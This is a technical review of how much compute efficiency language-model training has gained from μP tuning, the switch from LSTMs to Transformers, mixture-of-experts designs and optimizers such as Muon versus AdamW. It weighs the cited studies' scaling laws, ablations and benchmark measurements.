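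The best-known rule is the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. With an ordinary set-up, the best learning rate changes with the network's width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten in a small image classifier when the width went from 256 to 8,192.

The cause is easiest to see with Adam, which changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n inputs. The changes to its weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so one update moves the output about n times as much as a change to a single weight would. μP compensates by making the learning rate of these layers proportional to 1/n, so the hidden layers of a model 16 times wider get one-sixteenth of the learning rate. It also starts the final layer with smaller weights. Each update then has about the same effect at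 every width, and the best base learning rate stays roughly constant. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, for networks made only of linear layers, the best base learning rate converges to a constant as width grows.

In its largest test, *Tensor Programs V* tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the main training run.

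μP has limits. The theory assumes that width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed, whereas developers normally increase both. It also does not cover weight decay, which Qiu and colleagues found should fall in proportion to 1/width. They compared three newer optimizers with AdamW, and the measured gains held steady with model size when they applied both rules but faded quickly when they left the settings unscaled. A gain can therefore look scale-dependent only because researchers scaled its hyperparameters badly.

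The alternative is to fit a formula for the learning rate itself. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that the best rate was proportional to N^(−0.22)·D^(−0.35), where N is model size and D is the number of tokens. They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Both models did better on knowledge tests in English and Chinese with the fitted rate than with μP.

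Because the best learning rate depends on D, tuning with shortened runs can give the wrong rate for full-length training. Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates in runs with 5% of the Chinchilla number of tokens. If Zhou and colleagues' formula held for the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, the best rate in those runs would be about three times the best rate at full length. The formula comes from much larger models trained at a constant learning rate, so the exact factor may not apply, but an error of that size could easily affect a comparison.

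### Gains do not simply multiply

Multiplying the separately measured gains from individual changes can overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gain was 1.17 for a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, and 1.87 for moving the normalization step to the start of each layer. Multiplying these gains with those from smaller improvements gave a predicted gain of 3.55 for the post-2017 changes. When the researchers compared the modern model with one that had all the old components, the gain was only 1.33. For all changes since the LSTM, they predicted a gain of 21.7 and measured 7.9.

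They explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T did, because the old engine does not suit the other parts. Anyone who used this test to measure the engine's contribution to a century of progress would overestimate it, and would do the same for every other part tested this way.

Suppose a modern algorithm needs 1 unit of compute, 3 units with either of two components reverted, and 4 units with both reverted. Separate ablations show a gain of 3 for each component, which suggests a combined gain of 9, but the true combined gain is 4. Adding one component to the old algorithm cuts the compute only from 4 units to 3, a gain of 1.33, and two such gains multiply to about 1.8. When components depend on each other in this way, removing them one by one overstates the total gain, and adding them one by one understates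 it.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The two comparisons overlap, because the prediction of 21.7 includes the 3.55 as a factor, and in both cases the prediction is about 2.7 times too high. The combined gains also depend on how they are estimated. These come from fitted scaling laws. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, all changes together gave a gain of 5.9 and the post-2017 changes gave 2.7, which makes the prediction of 3.55 only about 30% too high. Multiplying single ablations overestimated the total with both methods, but the models were very small, so the experiments provide little evidence about how strongly components interact in large ones.

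### Loss and benchmark scores

Validation loss is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it is comparable only between models with the same tokenizer and training data. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model using the first tokenizer with a loss of 3.0 nats per token has a total loss of 750 nats on the text, while a model using the second with a loss of 3.5 nats per token has a total of 700. The second model predicts the text better even though its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes this problem.

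Runs trained on different datasets are harder to compare. Losses on held-out text from each dataset are not directly comparable, because each dataset has its own irreducible loss, and a shared test text favours whichever training set resembles it more. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but that evidence applies only when the training data stay the same. Researchers therefore usually compare datasets by benchmark scores.

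These scores measure something closer to what developers want, but they are noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 versions saved during a single training run of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across those versions. They judge a benchmark by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between different models with the variation between late versions of the same model. Averaging scores over several late versions improves the ratio, as does scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns instead of by its accuracy.

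Noise of this size can hide a modest gain. In the largest models that Wen and colleagues trained, Muon was about 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW by loss, but its average score on ten benchmarks was slightly lower, at 66.98 against 67.15. Loss and benchmark scores can also favour different choices. In *ArchSpace* (2026), every pretraining run finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. With α = 0.05, even a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 20% of the compute, so the choice of measure can decide which algorithm appears more efficient. *ArchSpace* uses both measures to choose its training settings.

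### What a FLOP count leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) based on FLOP does not measure time, memory or reliability. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's attention step, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so its CEG is 1.

Conversely, a gain can be overstated when a method adds work that researchers leave out of the count. Muon performs extra matrix calculations at each update. Qiu and colleagues exclude them from their compute totals, and Wen and colleagues compare the number of training tokens, on the grounds that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%. An overhead of 10% would only reduce a gain of 1.4 to about 1.27, but it would cancel a gain of 1.1.

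These comparisons also don't measure memory savings. Lion and Adam-mini store less information per weight than AdamW. Wen and colleagues found them at most 5% slower than AdamW, so they save little or no compute, but a developer who is short of memory might still prefer them.

Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes with small FLOP gains, such as RMSNorm (a simpler form of normalization), make training more stable. A CEG compares only runs that reached the chosen loss, so it leaves out the compute lost in failed runs.

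## Architectures: from LSTMs to Transformers and mixture-of-experts models

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is the clearest example of a scale-dependent gain in language models. The mixture-of-experts model, a later design, may be another, but researchers disagree about how large its gain is and whether it grows with scale.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time. It carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers as its memory, and learned "gates" control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much it adds at each token. Instead of carrying a running memory, the Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses an attention step that compares each token directly with the earlier ones and combines information from the most relevant. Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation for long texts, but a Transformer can process all the tokens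 of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This parallel processing saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so a CEG measured in FLOP doesn't include this benefit.

A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer in which each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, instead of the single large one in an ordinary Transformer. A small router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

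### Scaling LSTMs and Transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, about the same range as their Transformers. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which is very little compute by current standards.

Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). Melis and colleagues had retested several architectures with large-scale automatic tuning and found, to their surprise, that well-regularised standard LSTMs beat the newer designs. Regularisation keeps a model from memorising its training data. One common form, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which helps when a model trains many times on a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues had plenty of text, so they turned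 dropout off, and the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extending the fitted curves to typical 2017 levels of compute gives a ratio of about 77. These models are very weak; at a loss of 5.3, a model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

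The 29-fold figure involves some extrapolation. On the fitted curves, a gap that wide corresponds to an LSTM trained with roughly 10^18 FLOP, about ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, where there are LSTM results to fit, the gain doubles from about 7-fold to about 14-fold. Estimates at higher compute assume that the curves stay straight.

Changes to the Transformer since 2017 followed a different pattern. Putting four older components back into the modern design barely changed the scaling exponent, and testing components one at a time showed only modest gains:

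| Newer component | Older component | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization at the start of each layer | Normalization at the end | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

These models read only 128 tokens at a time, and the gain from rotary encoding may be larger on longer texts. Gundlach and colleagues did not run a scaling experiment on each component. The two complete designs have nearly equal scaling exponents, which is good evidence that the combined changes give a roughly constant gain, but the gain from one component could be growing with scale while another's shrinks.

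An earlier version of the paper put the Transformer's advantage at 6.3 and 26, compared with 7.9 and 29 in the newest, and tested LSTMs only up to 11.2 million parameters. The estimated total gain from all innovations up to 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360 between the two versions, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still gives the older total.

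### How far the LSTM result extends

The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for models trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic, and adds that the scale-dependence might itself vary with the scale at which researchers look for it. The essay still gives the result considerable weight, partly because there was already evidence that some architectures scale better than others.

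Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% and estimated a total gain of 485 to 35,860, keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. Holding the power law's coefficient fixed instead gives a wider range, 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is less informative because the altered curves no longer match the measured losses.

A small difference in loss would be enough to cause a 25% error in the gap. An error of that size is 0.0065, or about a tenth of the LSTM's exponent of 0.067. The LSTM fit covers roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and over that span a change of 0.0065 in the exponent shifts the excess loss by only 1.5%, or about 0.04 nats. If the settings suited the smallest LSTMs well but left the loss of the largest ones 0.04 nats higher than necessary, the true total would be near 485. Wen, Hall and colleagues lowered a Transformer's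 loss by almost that much, 0.035 nats, just by changing its batch size and warm-up period.

These LSTMs may not have been trained as well as they could have been. During training, Gundlach and colleagues passed error signals back through at most 32 tokens of the LSTM's input, whereas the Transformer learned from connections across all 128. They took the 32-token limit from settings that Melis and colleagues had developed for smaller datasets.

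Most of the largest LSTM's parameters are also in its embeddings. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the embeddings take up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, which processes the text. The largest Transformer has about 17 million parameters outside its embeddings. If an LSTM of this design grew to 10 billion parameters, the recurrent layer would hold more than four-fifths of them. The curve is therefore extrapolated to networks with a very different balance of parameters from those in the experiments, and it is hard to tell whether such networks would do better or worse than the curve predicts.

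Gundlach and colleagues address some of these concerns. They tried a two-layer LSTM, which was worse than the one-layer version at every scale and had a lower exponent. Varying the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 made relatively little difference. They concede that better tuning might still improve the LSTM's scaling, and cite the optimizer SGD as a precedent. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap.

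Other studies give mixed support for the difference in slope. Droppo and Elibol compared LSTMs and Transformers on speech in 2021 and found a steeper slope for Transformers. Bansal and colleagues studied how loss falls with more data and found little difference between ordinary Transformers and hybrids of Transformers and LSTMs. The hybrids keep some of the Transformer's attention, so this result doesn't rule out a difference between pure LSTMs and Transformers.

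Even if the gap were 25% narrower, the Transformer's advantage would grow with compute. That conclusion seems fairly secure for small models, but nobody has trained a large LSTM to test the projection that the advantage reaches a factor of thousands at modern scales.

### Estimates from published models and from small GPT-2 runs

Before running their experiments, Sanderson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gain from each innovation in their compute-dependent and compute-independent groups.

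They estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 20 to 50, based on translation results. They compared a base Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to the best earlier English–French system, which took 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. A larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. But the system in the second comparison was an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together. Ensembles use much more compute for a small gain in accuracy, so the upper estimate is probably too high. Neither comparison shows how the gain changes with scale, because each covers a single level of performance.

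For mixture-of-experts models, they estimated a 7- to 11-fold efficiency gain over dense models. The upper number comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that took 30.8 million on faster chips. They acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. The lower number, which they consider more reliable, comes from the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same computation per token.

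They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. Two of the innovations they tested change how attention works. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares some of the attention calculations to save memory.

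| Innovation | Classification | Estimate from published results | CEG, 50 million parameters | CEG, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
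| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half, from 3.48 to 1.80, when the model doubled in size. If that fall is real, these gains also shrink as models grow. The fall may equally be an effect of stopping training early, since they estimate that the full-size model needs about 600,000 steps to converge.

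Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the unmodified model's 3.542, yet its CEG is given as 0.96. The paper defines CEG so that a method matching the reference model's final loss within the same number of steps scores at least 1. Multi-query attention, which reached 3.535, has the same problem. The apparent rise from harmful to neutral is therefore weak evidence unless the discrepancy can be explained.

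Critics of an earlier version objected that the experiments included only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, so the results could not support a general claim about such methods. The newest version adds results for sparse attention, but it still has none comparing the Transformer with an older architecture and none for mixture-of-experts models. These two changes account for the largest gains on the list.

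Multi-query attention is designed to make a finished model faster and reduce its memory use, so it shouldn't be expected to improve training loss. In its original tests, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Sparse attention saves arithmetic mainly on long texts, and measuring efficiency by the number of steps misses the reduction in work per step.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the researchers, defines compute-independent innovations differently, as those whose benefits appear at small scale and then continue or accelerate. The Transformer would qualify because it was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in very small models, even though its gain grows with scale. The two-way classification thus conflates whether a gain is visible in small experiments with whether it changes with scale. Josephson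 acknowledges that the degree of compute-dependence varies and that the classifications rest partly on published literature instead of tests at many scales.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues did not train mixture-of-experts models, which are difficult to implement and measure at small sizes. Instead, they assumed a constant 2x gain in compute efficiency, based on others' comparisons. One set of vision models gained slightly less than 2x. In a language-model comparison, a dense model with twice the compute clearly beat the mixture-of-experts model, which implies a gain below 2x. Another group reported a 3x gain but did not find the best balance of parameters and data for each design.

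Forethought argues that this assumption understates both the gain and its dependence on scale. The best evidence for that view comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, who trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the CEG with a dense Transformer as the reference algorithm.

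They first fitted rules for the best learning rate, batch size and balance of parameters and data for both kinds of model. Then they varied the design of the mixture-of-experts models at training budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The activation ratio, the share of experts used for each token, mattered most. At every budget, the lowest ratio they tried, 0.8%, gave the lowest loss. Using more, smaller experts also lowered the loss up to a point, after which it rose again.

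Their fitted formula for the gain is

CEG = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log₁₀C + 0.0167·(log₂G)² − 0.117·log₂G)

where C is training compute, A is the activation ratio and Â is approximately A + 0.016. G is the granularity, which is twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. The paper writes only "log", but these bases reproduce its main results. Because Â is less than 1 for a sparse model, the gain rises as the exponent becomes more negative, which happens as C grows. With G set to 12, the formula gives these gains:

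| Training compute (FLOP) | 1 in 8 experts active | 1 in 32 experts active |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 10^22 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10^24 | 4.8 | 11.5 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the budgets in the main experiments. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gain for a model with 1 in 32 experts active grows by about 26%, while the Transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles.

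The table also explains part of the disagreement. A gain of 2 is about right for a moderately sparse model trained with 10^18 FLOP, but too low for a very sparse model trained with 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues say that their estimate holds the number of experts constant, and in their newest version they acknowledge that better ways of increasing that number might give scale-dependent gains. They left these methods out because the methods appeared after their study period ended in 2023.

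Another cause is the amount of training data. A reader commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an online summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, points out that mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter than dense models do. An experiment that uses the same ratio for both will understate the gain from mixture-of-experts. The commenter cites experiments from January 2025 that used the best ratio for each design, and reads them as showing a gain of about 3x with 1 in 8 experts active and about 6x with 1 in 32. Tian and colleagues also found that the two designs need different amounts of data. In their fits, the optimum at 10^20 FLOP is about 34 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model with 7.8% of its experts active, and 22 billion for a dense one.

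To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion for each token. They compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about one-seventh of the compute. If the gain had stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the formula would have predicted only about a fivefold gain, so the result supports continued growth. However, the test covers only one pair of models and a much shorter extrapolation than one to 10^24 FLOP or beyond. The formula also comes from loss curves with no irreducible loss term, which could distort predictions as models approach the minimum achievable loss.

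*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) implies a larger gain. According to Forethought, its fitted law gives a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times what Tian and colleagues' formula gives for a model with 1 in 32 experts active. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) writes the fine-grained law as

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other lower-case letters and the exponents are fitted constants. Granularity, G, appears only in the coefficient of the model-size term. Finer experts make that term smaller, but the constant a limits how far it can fall. Changing from one fixed granularity to another therefore shifts the curve without changing its slope, and saves a constant fraction of compute. A gain over dense models that grows with compute has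 to come from somewhere else, either from different exponents for dense models or from using finer experts as budgets increase.

Finer experts also increase routing overhead. In one of the experiments behind the fine-grained law, a granularity of 8 gave the best result, and at 16 the overhead outweighed the benefit. Tian and colleagues found the best value between 8 and 12 at all their compute budgets, but they define granularity differently, and their range corresponds to 16 to 24 on the fine-grained law's scale. When the router distributed tokens unevenly, their models performed worse and the best expert size was larger. Both the best design and the measured gain therefore depend on routing quality.

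Fitting a law that covers all these choices is difficult. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* compares five earlier laws and finds that each leaves out at least one important factor, such as granularity or the number of active parameters. It is also unsettled in theory whether adding experts changes the exponents of the scaling law. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged, so that the gain from extra experts would be roughly the same at every scale.

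On balance, a gain that grows slowly with compute fits the evidence better than a flat factor of 2, mainly because Tian and colleagues tuned both designs and measured them across a range of budgets. If a developer in 2023 had used a model with 1 in 32 experts active, replacing the factor of 2 with Tian and colleagues' estimate would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360 to about 12,000, assuming the gains multiply.

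Ling-mini-beta needed about a seventh of the dense model's training compute, but it has almost three times as many parameters, so it requires more memory. A team with only a few chips may not have enough memory for such a model, even when it has enough compute to train one.

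## Optimizers: whether speedups over AdamW survive at larger scale

An optimizer uses the gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, to update the weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Several newer optimizers train small models with less compute than AdamW, but researchers disagree about whether they also do so for larger ones.

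### How matrix-based optimizers differ from AdamW

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from weight decay, it changes the weight by

−η·m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size, but AdamW does this for each weight separately.

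Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon make use of the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the layer's gradient G into UΣVᵀ. U and V contain pairs of output and input directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure the gradient's strength along each pair. Muon discards Σ and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first pair of directions as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. In practice, Muon applies this step to a running average of gradients, and only in the hidden layers. AdamW usually updates the remaining parameters, including the embeddings.

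Shampoo, an older method, multiplies G on both sides by inverse powers of running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. Without the averaging, its usual form also reduces to UVᵀ. SOAP runs Adam along the main directions that Shampoo finds.

### A speedup that shrinks as models grow

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in models with 130 million to 520 million parameters. They trained each size on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data (20 tokens per parameter). Optimizers that treat each weight separately, as AdamW does, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast, and the largest speedup was 1.4 times, in the smallest model.

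For the few optimizers also trained at 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times. NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW, did about as well as Muon and SOAP. A scaling law fitted to these experiments predicts that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

At a fixed model size, by contrast, the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers rose with the number of training tokens. Muon performed best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, while SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, performed best at eight times. SOAP also beat Muon in a 300-million-parameter model trained on 16 times the Chinchilla amount. Training compute alone therefore doesn't determine the speedup, which in these experiments grew when extra compute went to more tokens and shrank when it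 went to more parameters.

The evidence is weakest at 1.2 billion parameters, where Wen and colleagues took most of the settings from formulas fitted to smaller models. They checked the AdamW formula against a full search at the Chinchilla amount of data, and its settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They report no equivalent check for Muon. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, settings that left Muon's loss 1.2% too high would make a true speedup of 1.4 times look like 1.1 times.

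### A speedup that holds

Qiu and colleagues used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, and trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then scaled the learning rate by μP and weight decay by 1/width for the larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW across these sizes.

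μP makes Adam's learning rate in the hidden layers fall as 1/width, but Muon needs no such reduction, because all the singular values of its update are 1, so the update can't stretch an input by more than the learning rate, however wide the layer is. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the correct learning rate is proportional to √(d_out/d_in), which stays constant if both grow together.

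Applying AdamW's rule to Muon makes the steps too small in wide models. When Qiu and colleagues scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, its speedup over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1x, about what Wen and colleagues had found at a similar size.

Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. Many implementations multiply the weight-decay coefficient by the learning rate. AdamW's learning rate falls as models get wider, so the actual decay falls too. Muon's learning rate can stay constant, but the decay then becomes too strong unless the developer lowers the coefficient. Wen and colleagues used this multiplied form and adjusted only Muon's learning rate for their largest models. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because their smaller experiments had suggested that one weight-decay value was close to the best at every size, and the two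 studies also used different data and batch sizes.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their rules by doubling and halving each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay in the larger models, which did not improve the results. This is good evidence that a steady gain is available up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence for much larger models, and Qiu and colleagues warn that μP may need a correction when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

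### Batch size and larger models

Other comparisons range from a steady doubling of efficiency to a gain that fades. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues criticize that study for using the same settings for both optimizers and for comparing models before training had finished. Their results, with a better-tuned AdamW, suggest that a factor of 2 is too high.

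Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the gains of matrix-based optimizers shrank with scale. Two methods that smooth out noise in the gradient, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smoothing helps more with small batches because their gradients are noisier, and Muon does better as batches grow and the noise falls.

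An optimizer's gain can depend on the compute budget through batch size, even when it does not depend on model size. Developers of large models spread each batch over many chips, which favours large batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, reports that Muon needs fewer extra tokens than AdamW when batches become very large. A comparison using small batches would not show this advantage.

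The same problem affects *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, which covers models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew, but the main experiments used batches of only about 65,000 tokens at every size. The paper's own optimizer, ADANA, had a gain over AdamW that increased with model size and reached about 1.4. ADANA averages gradients over a growing stretch of past training, while AdamW's averages cover a fixed number of recent steps.

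Direct comparisons in larger models are rare. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW at four sizes from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise, so the results may not carry over to language models. Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW at all four sizes for most of the training. But each Muon step required more computation and communication between chips, and over part of the training AdamW reached the same loss in fewer hours.

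Developers have also adopted Muon for some of the largest language models. Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Microsoft used Muon to train MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion. These models show that Muon works at that scale, but not how much compute it saved, which would require a comparison with an equally well-tuned AdamW run of similar size.

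Muon also needs adjustments at scale. Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the gradient matrix, usually five times. In a common version, each application multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, so five applications multiply it by about 480. A singular value of 0.0001 would therefore reach only about 0.05, when it should be close to 1.

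*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the typical singular values in most layers fell roughly as the model's size to the power −0.25. In some late layers the power was as steep as −0.96, so a model ten times larger would have singular values about nine times smaller. The usual five applications of Muon's polynomial would then fail in those layers at the largest scales. More applications or better-chosen polynomials would solve the problem, and DeepSeek-V4, a large model, uses ten applications. Without such a change, Muon's gain could fade for a reason that has little to do with the underlying method.

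### Whether optimizers change the scaling exponent

In simplified theories, such as the random-feature model of Ramani and Jain, a better optimizer can have a larger scaling exponent, so its gain keeps growing with compute. Most measurements on language models show little difference in exponent between optimizers. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, so the two newer optimizers save a roughly constant fraction of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* extracts exponents of 0.049 to 0.051 from the results of Qiu and colleagues. Few studies could detect a gap of 0.001 between two such exponents, but it would raise the gain by about a third over a millionfold increase in compute.

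*Logarithmic-time Schedules* fits a more flexible formula to five optimizers:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and a is the same for every optimizer. The first power law falls steeply and matters most in small runs. The second falls slowly and dominates in large ones. The steep exponent c was between 0.211 and 0.218 for all five optimizers, and the shallow exponent f was 0.029 or 0.030. The paper concludes that the better optimizers shift the curve without changing its slope.

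This is compatible with the finding that ADANA's gain increases with model size, because a gain can grow throughout the tested range and still have a ceiling. ADANA's fitted curve differs from AdamW's mainly in the shallow term, where e is 2.64 instead of 2.68. In small runs, much of the fall in loss comes from the steep term, where the two optimizers hardly differ. As the steep term shrinks, ADANA's advantage in the shallow term saves a larger share of compute. The published coefficients imply a CEG of about 1.3 at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP and 1.5 at 3.6 × 10^20, levelling off at about 1.65. These values are approximate because the coefficients are rounded.

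The evidence on plain SGD is more limited. Gundlach and colleagues found no difference in exponent between Adam and SGD, but Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, give a theoretical reason to expect one. They used a random-feature model to analyse signSGD, a common simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. SignSGD's exponent can be larger than SGD's when gradient noise limits how fast SGD's loss falls. Lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the noise, which can increase signSGD's exponent further.

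That analysis covers a linear model, so it may not apply to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train larger Transformers with SGD in batches of more than 128 examples, so the exponents in their result may not be equal at the large batch sizes that developers use.

Extrapolating a gain requires care even when exponents are equal. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that MuonH, a modified Muon, was 1.19 times as efficient as Muon in models with 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. It applies this factor to a run of 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP and estimates a saving of 16%. That run uses nearly 50 times as much compute as the largest experiment, and about 700 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Wen and colleagues found that optimizer gains change with the amount of data per parameter, so the difference in data may matter as much as the difference in compute.

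### When tuning gets worse with scale

The conflicting results on Muon suggest that a steady gain can seem to shrink when an optimizer's settings suit larger models less well. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how tuning affects such a trend by comparing two versions of Muon. One used a constant weight-decay coefficient, and the other, Muon-SW, reduced the coefficient as the learning rate fell. When both used the same settings in the smallest model, Muon-SW was 1.52 times as efficient. After Xin tuned each version separately, the gain was only 1.03. Xin then repeated the comparison in larger models, measuring loss in bits per byte of text:

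| Active parameters | Muon-SW's advantage with shared settings | Muon-SW's advantage after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
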